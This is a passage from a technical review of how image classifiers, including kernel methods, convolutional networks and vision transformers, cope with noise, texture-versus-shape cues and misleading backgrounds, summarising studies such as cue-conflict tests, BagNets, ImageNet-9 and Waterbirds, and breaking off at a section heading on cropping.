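In their theoretical model, the inputs vary in *d* directions, but the label depends on only *d*₀ of them. The inputs vary *r*² times as much in these signal directions as in the others. Kernel methods then behave as if the inputs had *D* dimensions, where *D* is the larger of *d*₀ and *d*/*r*². The number of training examples they need to learn a polynomial of degree *ℓ* is roughly *D* to the power *ℓ*.

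Suppose 16 of 1,024 directions matter, and the classifier has to learn a polynomial of degree 2. If those 16 vary 64 times as much as the others, a kernel needs on the order of 16², or 256, examples. If all directions vary equally, it needs on the order of 1,024², or about a million. For neural networks, Ghorbani and colleagues proved only that the best approximation available to a network of a given size does not depend on *r*, not that training finds it.

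The model suggests why kernels often do well on ordinary images. Most of an image's variation is in its low frequencies, and the label also depends mainly on them, so the irrelevant directions are already weak. Strengthening those directions with noise should hurt kernels more than networks.

The researchers tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, by adding high-frequency noise to both the training and the test images. Several kernel methods and a network with one hidden layer had similar accuracy on the original images. All of them became less accurate as noise was added, but the kernel methods lost accuracy much faster. A second test involved telling aeroplanes from cats in greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Without noise, the network was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than an infinitely wide kernel. The gap grew to 4.5 points when the noise was three times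 as strong as the image.

Unlike a plant background next to a picture, this noise also covers up any useful information in the fine detail. Some of the network's own loss of accuracy may therefore reflect missing information rather than a failure to ignore noise. Ghorbani and colleagues also ran the opposite test, replacing the lowest frequencies with random patterns that had the same mean and covariance as real images. The kernels again lost accuracy faster than the network. That test mainly measures how well a classifier uses the weaker cues that remain, since the noise replaced the most useful part of the image.

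### Kernels that learn features

If kernels fail because their features are fixed, one that adapts its features should do better. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) built one in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, called the convolutional recursive feature machine. It fits an ordinary convolutional kernel to the training images, then measures how the prediction changes with each pixel in each patch. It averages the results into a matrix that shows which patterns affect the prediction most. It then uses the matrix to strengthen those patterns in every patch, refits the kernel and repeats the process. A deep version does this in several layers.

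Beaglehole and colleagues tried both versions on two of Karp's tasks, recognising black and white bars and recognising MNIST digits, both on Gaussian noise. Both versions were far more accurate than the fixed kernel when the noise was strong. The deep version improved on the single-layer one by up to 5% on the digits. Neither version learns its features by gradient descent, as neural networks do, so the ability to ignore noise comes from learning features and is not unique to networks.

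The advantage on noisy backgrounds did not always carry over to ordinary photographs. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 81.4% with the fixed kernel to 87.3% with the deep feature machine. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 67.7% to 68.0%, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it stayed at 37.6%. The fixed kernel also beat a network with three convolutional layers on both CIFAR datasets.

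### Other network designs

How easily a network learns to ignore noise also depends on its design. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, made the patch model more realistic by adding noise to the signal patch as well. They compared a convolutional network with a locally connected network and a fully connected one, all with a soft threshold. Like the convolutional network, the locally connected network processes one patch at a time, but it learns a separate filter for each position. The fully connected network combines all the pixels at once.

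Let *k* now be the total number of patches. For training by gradient descent and similar methods, the number of examples needed is, up to constants, logarithms and a shared factor of *σ*²:

- at most *k* + *d* for the convolutional network;
- at least *kd* for the locally connected network;
- at least *k*²*d* for the fully connected network.

With 100 patches of 100 numbers each, these expressions come to 200, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The convolutional network needs the fewest examples because each one improves the single filter it uses everywhere. The locally connected network has to learn the signal separately in each position, and the fully connected network also has to learn which pixels belong together. A threshold therefore explains only part of the convolutional network's success.

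Vision transformers combine patches with attention, which scores each patch and then takes a weighted sum. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) analysed a task in which only one item in a sequence determines the answer. An ideal rule for this task finds the item that best matches a hidden pattern and applies a linear formula to that item alone. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, extended the task to sequences of varying length and compared ways of turning scores into weights.

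Standard attention uses the softmax, so an item's weight is proportional to e raised to its score. Linear attention, a simpler variant, uses 1 plus the score. Suppose the relevant item in a sequence of 100 scores 10 and the others score 0. Softmax attention gives the relevant item 99.6% of the weight, while linear attention gives it only 10%. The softmax therefore has much the same effect as the convolutional network's threshold.

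Duranthon and colleagues proved that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on this task if it has the right weights, and that linear attention cannot. With limited training examples, softmax attention no longer reaches the optimum but still does better than linear attention. But if nothing distinguishes the relevant item from the others in a sequence of 100, even the best predictor can explain only 1% of the variation in the answers.

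### Learning to ignore takes examples

Networks sometimes fail to ignore irrelevant material. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks to decide whether a picture contained a handwritten 3 among other digits. They kept the digits the same size but enlarged the picture from 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which reduced the 3's share of the area from 19.1% to 0.075%. They also increased the number of other digits from 2 to 400.

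With about 11,000 training images, the networks reached reasonable accuracy when the 3 filled more than 0.3% of the picture. Below that, accuracy was poor or no better than chance. More training images helped, especially when the 3 was small, but the number required rose rapidly as the 3's share of the picture fell. Networks with more channels also did better, and the researchers suggest that the extra channels give a network more capacity to learn what to ignore.

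The type of clutter also mattered. Some networks could not fit even their training images when the 3 filled a very small share of the picture, although they could memorise the same number of images of pure Gaussian noise. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest that structured clutter may be harder for networks than Gaussian noise. Success on the Gaussian patches in Karp's theorem may therefore predict success on crowded photographs poorly.

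Even a network that learns to ignore the background may need extra examples to do so. D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *The Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Is Degraded by Unnecessary Input Dimensions*, using backgrounds with no important link to the label. They trained networks on different numbers of examples and measured data efficiency as the area under the resulting accuracy curve.

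In their simplest experiments, adding pure noise inputs reduced data efficiency, while adding redundant copies or combinations of useful inputs did not. For linear regression, they showed that noise inputs act like a regulariser whose strength depends on the number of noise inputs. This occasionally improved accuracy, but usually the strength was wrong for the task. With MNIST digits placed on photographs of scenes, larger backgrounds clearly reduced a convolutional network's accuracy when it had 20 training examples per class. With more examples, background size made hardly any difference.

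The most realistic test used the Stanford Dogs photographs, on the assumption that a dog's breed has little to do with its surroundings. A ResNet-18 learned more efficiently when the researchers made the background black, and most efficiently when they cropped out the background and enlarged the dog. Once the background was black, centring the dogs and making them all the same size made little difference. Learning to ignore the background therefore took more examples than learning to recognise dogs in different positions and sizes.

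## Tests on trained models: shape, texture and colour

Shape, texture and colour are harder to separate than an object and its background, because the same pixels carry all three. Researchers alter test images to find out which of the three a trained network uses. The best-known experiment of this kind suggested that standard networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, while people rely on shape. Later tests support only part of this conclusion.

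### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. In their best-known example, a standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant".

They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, divided equally among 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. For animals, the texture photograph was usually a close-up of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, it often showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

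They then combined the pictures by style transfer. A program adjusts an image's pixels so that a trained network's internal responses at each position resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the layout, while the overall statistics of the responses, regardless of position, resemble those for the texture photograph. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of categories, or 1,280 in total. They excluded 80 from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category.

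Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

The shape bias is *S* / (*S* + *T*), where *S* is the number of answers that match the shape and *T* the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. If a network gives the shape's category for 240 images, the texture's for 720 and some other category for 240, its shape bias is 25%.

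People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Telling people to ignore the textures barely changed the answers, and people told to ignore the shapes still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried removing texture without adding a conflicting one. The networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. They may have failed on the drawings because these look nothing like their training photographs, a problem the cue-conflict images were meant to avoid. In another control, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture and left the surroundings white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, so its size depends partly on how the images are made.

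### Recognition from small patches

A network has little need to learn the overall shape of objects to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge (2019) demonstrated this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, using networks called BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its larger kernels replaced by single-pixel ones, so that each unit's output depends on only a small square of the image. The network calculates the evidence for each class in every patch, averages it over the whole image and applies the softmax. It ignores how the patches are arranged, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary picture of a bicycle.

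A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel image, reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy. With 17-pixel patches, each about 0.6% of the area, accuracy was 80.5%, roughly the level of AlexNet. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scores 92.9%. Some useful patches did not show the object. One BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold their catch up for the camera.

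Brendel and Bethge also looked for the same behaviour in ordinary networks. When they scrambled images in a way that kept the local statistics but destroyed the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked separate parts of an image, one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking distant parts together equals the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks combined information over longer distances.

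These results only partly support the texture account. Overall shape was unnecessary for most images, but a small patch can contain a small shape as well as texture. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, for example, and eyes and legs were important for other animals.

### Preference and reliance

A cue-conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. A network that always follows one cue in these tests can still rely heavily on the other, meaning that it would lose a lot of accuracy if the other cue were deleted.

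Suppose a network sorts photographs into 16 categories. Texture is clear in 70% of the photographs and shape in 80%, and every photograph has at least one clear cue. A clear cue always indicates the correct category. The network uses texture when it is clear and shape otherwise, so its accuracy is 100%. On cue-conflict images with clear textures, its shape bias is 0%. Yet removing shape from the photographs would lower its accuracy to about 72%, including correct random guesses, because the network relies on shape whenever texture is unclear.

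Removing texture, the winning cue, would also lower accuracy, to about 81%. It could help only if texture often indicated the wrong class in the test photographs. Style transfer creates that mismatch in cue-conflict images, for example by putting elephant skin on a cat, but it does not occur in photographs of real cats. A cue-conflict image also has no correct label until the researcher chooses to count shape or texture as correct, so it cannot show whether ignoring one of them would improve accuracy on photographs.

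### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore measured reliance by test-time removal. They also raised three objections to the cue-conflict images and the way people responded to them:

- The transferred texture brings colour and pieces of shape with it, such as contours, so a "texture" answer may not depend on texture.
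- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence across the image therefore receives more evidence for the texture's category.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories for their own test. To remove global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the parts of an object. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

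The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

| Classifier | No global shape | No local shape | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
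| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that standard convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training, with stronger data augmentation and longer schedules, greatly reduced the accuracy that a network of the same design lost without local shape. But some other recent designs, such as EfficientNet, kept only about a quarter of their accuracy without it.

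Removing a cue did not raise the accuracy of any classifier in the table. The test images were ordinary photographs, chosen mostly because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, so the cues probably pointed to the same class in most of them.

The comparison between texture and shape is less reliable because the treatments differ in strength. In the researchers' measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A stronger texture filter might have caused a larger drop in accuracy, but it would also have damaged shape.

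Shuffling also damages local patterns, not just shape. A 6-by-6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into tiles about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch fits entirely inside one tile in only about 2% of its possible positions, so nearly all the patches a BagNet uses would contain an artificial edge. The standard ResNet-50's fall to 28% is therefore good evidence that it needs intact local patterns, but weaker evidence that those patterns are shapes. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their treatments leave artefacts and cannot isolate a cue completely. In a further test that suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with shape alone, worse with texture alone and very poorly with colour alone.

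The ranking also depends on the task. In tests of trained ResNet-50 networks, removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, while reducing texture did so on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing differ mainly in their surface patterns.

### Measuring each cue on its own

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, questioned the shape-bias score. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same score, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. Shape bias can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture but no better at recognising shape.

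Limiting the answers to 16 categories hides further failures. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it gets credit for "cat" because rabbits are not on the list. With the restricted list, convolutional networks identified the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 30%. When Kim and colleagues counted only the first choice among all 1,000 classes, these figures fell to 4% and 21%.

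When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both the shape and the texture in the images, participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People may therefore have strongly preferred shape in the original experiment partly because they could not recognise some of the textures.

The researchers' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images that each show only shape or only texture. Ten classes, including hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and ten others, including strawberry and cheetah, have a distinctive texture. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Convolutional networks, choosing among all 1,000 classes, averaged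 46% on shapes and 63% on textures.

REFINED-BIAS scores each cue separately by how high the network ranks the correct class. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100, and the score is the average over all images. Kim and colleagues call these averages shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so the strong preference for texture disappeared.

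Because the shape and texture images come from different classes, equal scores do not mean that the network would weigh the two cues equally in one photograph. White contours on black are also unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, so the shape score partly measures how well it recognises drawings. The results also depend on the choice of classes. As part of validating their images, Kim and colleagues checked whether training methods meant to encourage the use of shape increased the network's preference for shape. All four groups of methods increased it on the chosen classes, but none had a statistically significant effect on classes with less distinctive cues.

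### The shape of the whole object

Contour drawings contain small parts as well as a complete outline, so a network could recognise them without combining distant parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) removed this possibility with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. An image generator made each pair by refining both arrangements at the same time.

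A network gets credit only if it classifies both images in a pair correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the small patterns where pieces meet are not enough to solve the task. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

Accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to this ability. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP's vision transformer, which is the same size but was trained on images and text, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were similar, at 76.4% and 75.0%. The anagrams are computer-generated paintings, so some of the difference may come from SigLIP's greater familiarity with paintings.

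Doshi and colleagues also restricted how image patches exchange information inside DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%. The score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could exchange information only with its near neighbours, but changed little when each could do so only with distant patches. The network therefore recognised the anagrams by combining distant parts of the image.

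Training on stylised images, in which texture no longer indicates the class, greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, did the same. Across all 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score also correlated more strongly with how much a network used the object instead of the background (0.76, against 0.32 for shape bias).

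### What remains of texture bias

"Local bias" describes older convolutional networks better than "texture bias". These networks choose texture over shape on stylised images, but the local features they use include small shapes, and a standard ResNet-50 recognised shape and texture about equally well when each appeared alone. They also make little use of how an object's parts are arranged overall, as the BagNet comparison and ResNet-50's low anagram score suggest.

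Modern training changes how much a network relies on local shape more than it changes the network's preference for texture over shape. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, the improved ResNet-50 kept far more of its accuracy than the standard one, but networks trained with similar recipes still have a shape bias of about 20%. Switching to a transformer does not guarantee whole-object recognition, since the transformer trained on labelled images failed on most anagrams.

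Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, usually classify images by shape rather than texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) had such models classify the original cue-conflict images and found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, whose image encoder many of these models use, scored about 60%. The models tested included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old.

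Gavrikov and colleagues also changed a model's shape bias by rewording the question. Telling the model to identify the shape or the texture moved the bias between 49% and 72%, while the share of answers that matched either cue changed little. Since the weights stayed the same, the model must have had information about both cues, and the question influenced which one it reported. A texture bias in such a model therefore depends partly on how the model interprets the task.

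### Does shape bias predict accuracy?

Shape bias does not reliably predict accuracy on ordinary photographs, because even the direction of the relationship depends on which networks researchers compare. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) found a positive correlation of 0.45 across 624 ImageNet networks of many designs, which means shape bias accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) had found a similar relationship across a narrower range of networks.

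Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found the opposite when they compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Networks with a higher shape bias had lower accuracy on in-distribution tests, with no major exceptions. A network trained with 100 million additional images generally did better than the standard one, but both had a shape bias of 21%. On drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, networks with a higher shape bias were somewhat more accurate, at least among those trained without adversarial training.

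Kim and colleagues reproduced both patterns on the cue-conflict images: shape bias rose with accuracy when they varied the design, and fell as accuracy rose when they varied the training. Their separate scores help to explain the negative relationship, as these four versions of ResNet-50 illustrate. A1 and V2 are modern training recipes.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
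|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| A1 | 80.1% | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| V2 | 80.3% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Strong adversarial training | 56.1% | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias, yet it is the worst of the four at recognising objects by shape alone. The modern recipes improved recognition of both shape and texture and left the shape bias almost unchanged. Across 32 training methods for ResNet-50, more accurate networks tended to score higher on both cues. Kim and colleagues found the same among versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

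The pattern does not extend to convolutional networks of different designs, among which the more accurate ones had higher shape sensitivity but lower texture sensitivity. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, and was 46.4% accurate. A ResNet with 152 layers scored 0.64 for shape and 0.52 for texture, and was 78.3% accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the size of the image region that affects each unit explains much of this trade-off, since shape sensitivity rose closely with region size.

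Even where both scores rise with accuracy, the correlation does not show that using more of a cue makes a network more accurate. The modern recipes change the augmentation, training length and often the loss function at once. A recipe that makes a network better at recognising objects in general would also help it recognise contour drawings and rearranged patches.

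## Tests on trained models: backgrounds and small sets of pixels

Researchers can delete or replace an image's background while leaving the object almost untouched, or delete pixels a few at a time until only those a network needs to reach its answer remain. Deleting the background usually lowered accuracy, but it raised accuracy on images whose background suggested the wrong class.

### ImageNet-9

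In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The dataset has 450 test images per class in eight versions. For most of the altered versions, a program cut out the object along its outline, but for two of them the researchers removed the whole rectangle around the object.

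The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on each version. One was trained on 5,045 images per class, and the other on about four times as many. Random guessing would give 11%.

| Object | Background | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Unchanged | From the same class | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Unchanged | From a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% |
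| Unchanged | From the next class on the list | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Unchanged | Black | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Black silhouette | Unchanged | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| Black rectangle | Unchanged | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Rectangle filled with copies of the background | Unchanged | 40.5% | 43.6% |

Both networks did best with a background from the right class, worse with no background, and worst with a background from a random class. Deleting the background therefore helped when it came from a random class.

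The background gap is the accuracy with backgrounds from the right class minus the accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. In the table, it is 20.2 percentage points for the smaller training set and 14.3 for the larger one. Both accuracies are measured on cut-and-pasted images, so any damage from the editing should largely cancel out. The second network lost 6.4 points even when the new background came from the right class, so pasting does matter.

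Networks of five designs trained on the larger nine-class set had gaps of 13 to 22 points, while five networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14. But a network with a smaller gap is not always more accurate when the background is wrong. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 76.3%, almost the same as the one trained on nine classes. Its gap was only 6.0 points because it scored much lower with backgrounds from the right class, 82.3% compared with 89.9% for the nine-class network.

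Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training reduces the gap. Training with finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, and more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

The last rows of the table slightly overstate how much the backgrounds reveal, because a removed rectangle still shows the object's size, which is a clue to its class. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on these images, although it had never seen a real background.

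### Which images need their background

Xiao and colleagues measured how often the background decided a network's answer by comparing its predictions on three versions of each test image: the original, the object on a random background and the background alone. The network needed the original background for about 35% of the images, because it classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. The original background misled the network in only 3% of images, where the network recognised the object on a random background but gave the same wrong answer for the original and for the background alone.

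These figures are for networks trained on the smaller nine-class set, and the 35% is probably too high. A random background removes a clue, but it can also suggest a wrong class, and the pasting itself can cause errors. Accuracy was 32 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on the originals, and 12 of those points were already lost when the new background came from the right class.

The researchers also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most harmful insect background made a ResNet-50 predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. When the researchers could choose any insect background for each object, the share rose to 67%. These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary change of background affects predictions.

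Among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to do better on every version of the images, including those with only a background, so they extracted more information from backgrounds. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy improved faster on images with changed backgrounds than on backgrounds alone, and the background gap tended to shrink. The gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate of the five networks (67.9% on ImageNet) and 7.8 points for the most accurate (80.0%).

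### Lost information and unfamiliar images

A network may do worse without the background partly because the images are unfamiliar. The ImageNet-9 results roughly separate this effect from the loss of information. The network trained on the smaller set of original images scored 86.0% on originals and 63.2% on objects against black, a fall of 22.7 points. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects against black, and it scored 84.2% on test images of the same kind, only 1.8 points below the first network's score on originals. The objects alone therefore contained enough information for much higher accuracy than 63.2%, and the other 21 points of the fall reflect what the first network had learned.

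Strangeness may account for only part of those 21 points. The first network may have relied on backgrounds and learned less about the objects than the second, which had to learn from them. Cutting out an object also reveals its location and outline, which could make up for some of the lost information.

Adding information can be just as disruptive. The network trained on objects against black scored 54.6% on the original photographs, 30 points lower than on images without backgrounds. The photographs still contained the objects, but they also had backgrounds, which the network had not learned to ignore.

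### Backgrounds that fit less and less

In ImageNet-9, a background is either right or wrong for an object. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) measures how accuracy changes as the mismatch grows. Its dataset, ImageNet-OOC1k, contains 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes and 1,137 backgrounds in which a program replaced the original object with plausible scenery.

To measure the mismatch, the researchers compared class weights in the last layer of ten trained networks. This layer has a list of weights for each class, and classes that the network treats as similar tend to have similar lists. The researchers averaged the differences between lists over the ten networks, then ranked all classes by their distance from the class of the object originally in the scene. For a background that once contained a hen, other birds would be close and most furniture would be far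 away.

One study tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. Replacing the background with black, white or random noise lowered top-1 accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points, with little difference among the three. Given only the backgrounds, six representative networks averaged 13.3% top-1 accuracy, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the six networks' wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one.

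The researchers then pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds, making 953,862 images. All 35 networks were less accurate on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones, by about 9 to 19 points depending on the network.

Pasting could also have contributed to this decline, for example if the objects on unrelated backgrounds happened to be smaller or harder to recognise. When Bersch and colleagues adjusted for position, size and the difficulty of each object and background, the average decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points. On a separate sample, adjusting for visible edges around the objects hardly changed the result.

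The decline depends partly on the distance measure. It also appeared with distances from several independently trained networks, but distances based on word meanings or a dictionary's hierarchy of terms gave differently shaped curves. Natural scenes caused most of the average decline, while in scenes such as rooms and streets, accuracy more often rose with distance. The researchers suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

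Some errors occurred even though the network had detected the object. The transformer ViT-B/16 bases its answer on a summary token that collects information from all the image patches. Bersch and colleagues applied the final classifier to each patch separately and found misclassified images in which it assigned many patches to the correct class. For 98.7% of these images, the correct class was among the network's five most probable answers.

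They then tried a rule that replaces the network's first choice with its second when the two have similar scores, the patches that support the second are more tightly clustered, and the two classes are not closely related. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Including other corrections, it raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The researchers chose the rule's settings using the same 75,000 images, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

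### Plain grey against real backgrounds

If an unsuitable background misleads a network, replacing it with a plain colour should raise accuracy. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) reports measurements consistent with this. Li cut out eight kinds of object, such as cars, cats and aeroplanes, and eight kinds of background, such as sky, grass and sea, from a public collection of photographs, then pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 100 images of each combination. ImageNet classifiers had to choose among the eight kinds of object, and Li compared their accuracy on these images with their accuracy on the same objects against grey.

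Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy was higher with grey than with the real background in 58 of the 64 combinations, and the mean difference over all 64 was about 11 percentage points. In the other six, the real background was better by at most 1.3 points. Aeroplanes lost the most accuracy, dropping 51 points in front of buildings, but they also lost 4 to 6 points in front of clouds or sky, where one might expect the background to help. Li's backgrounds were crops filled almost entirely with one material, so they may have contained fewer clues than a complete scene.

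Li also tested whether different classifiers have trouble with the same backgrounds. Li used the 20 classifiers to choose the hardest pairing, which gives each kind of object a different kind of background, and then tested another 20 classifiers on this pairing with new photographs. To limit the effect of pasting, Li first pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded six of these classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

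Both conditions used the same objects and the same backgrounds, so the difference came from how they were combined. Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the difference. Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy generally lost more, which fits the finding on ImageNet-9 that changed backgrounds affect better networks less.

### Deleting the background on Waterbirds

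Waterbirds is useful for testing deletion because its backgrounds are often misleading by design. Its images show land birds and water birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images.

In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) tested their network on 1,000 of these test images with and without backgrounds. The network uses other models to divide an image into regions, such as parts of the bird, and then combines the evidence from each region. To remove the background, the researchers kept only the pixels inside these regions and filled the rest with the image's average colour.

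Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.7% to 84.1%, because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell by about 9 points in both groups with matching backgrounds, from about 98% to 89%, and rose by 7 to 8 points in the two groups with mismatched backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. With only the background visible, worst-group accuracy was 30.3%.

Whether the deletion helps on average therefore depends on the proportion of test images with matching backgrounds. With the same results in each group, average accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points if 95% of the test images had matched, as in training. It would have risen if all the backgrounds had been mismatched.

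This network was also unusually well suited to the deletion, because it was trained on images of separate regions with the rest masked out. The regions it kept came from its own preprocessing, and Eisenberg and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic of their network, not as a benchmark.

Ordinary networks show a similar trade-off. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) removed or replaced the image backgrounds for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on Waterbirds. They did the same with UrbanCars, where both the scene and a second object usually match the type of car. The table gives averages over the two networks.

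| Dataset | Images | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 75.8% | 85.7% |
| Waterbirds | Cue matches the label | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| UrbanCars | All | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| UrbanCars | Worst group | 47.7% | 63.8% |
| UrbanCars | Cue matches the label | 98.3% | 90.7% |

After the cue was removed, accuracy was higher on the full set of images than on those where the cue had matched, so the networks must have done better on the mismatched images. This is puzzling, because one would expect little difference between matched and mismatched images if the cue were really gone.

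Wang and Lu also tried to remove the cue inside the network. They ran each network on an image with the cue and on a copy without it, then replaced the first run's internal values at the cue's location with those from the second. In the early layers, this had nearly the same effect as deleting the cue from the image. In most cases, the replacement stopped working past the middle of the network, typically 57% to 66% of the way through, even though the cue still influenced the answer. By then, information about the cue had spread beyond its original location.

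The researchers therefore trained a small additional network to choose a layer for each image and fill in the values that the cue's location would have had without the cue. On Waterbirds, this gave 96.3% accuracy overall and 93.8% in the worst group, better than deleting the background from the image. The method requires the cue's location. The researchers also trained the network on labelled examples with the cue removed, so its advantage does not come from deletion alone.

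### Cropping the image

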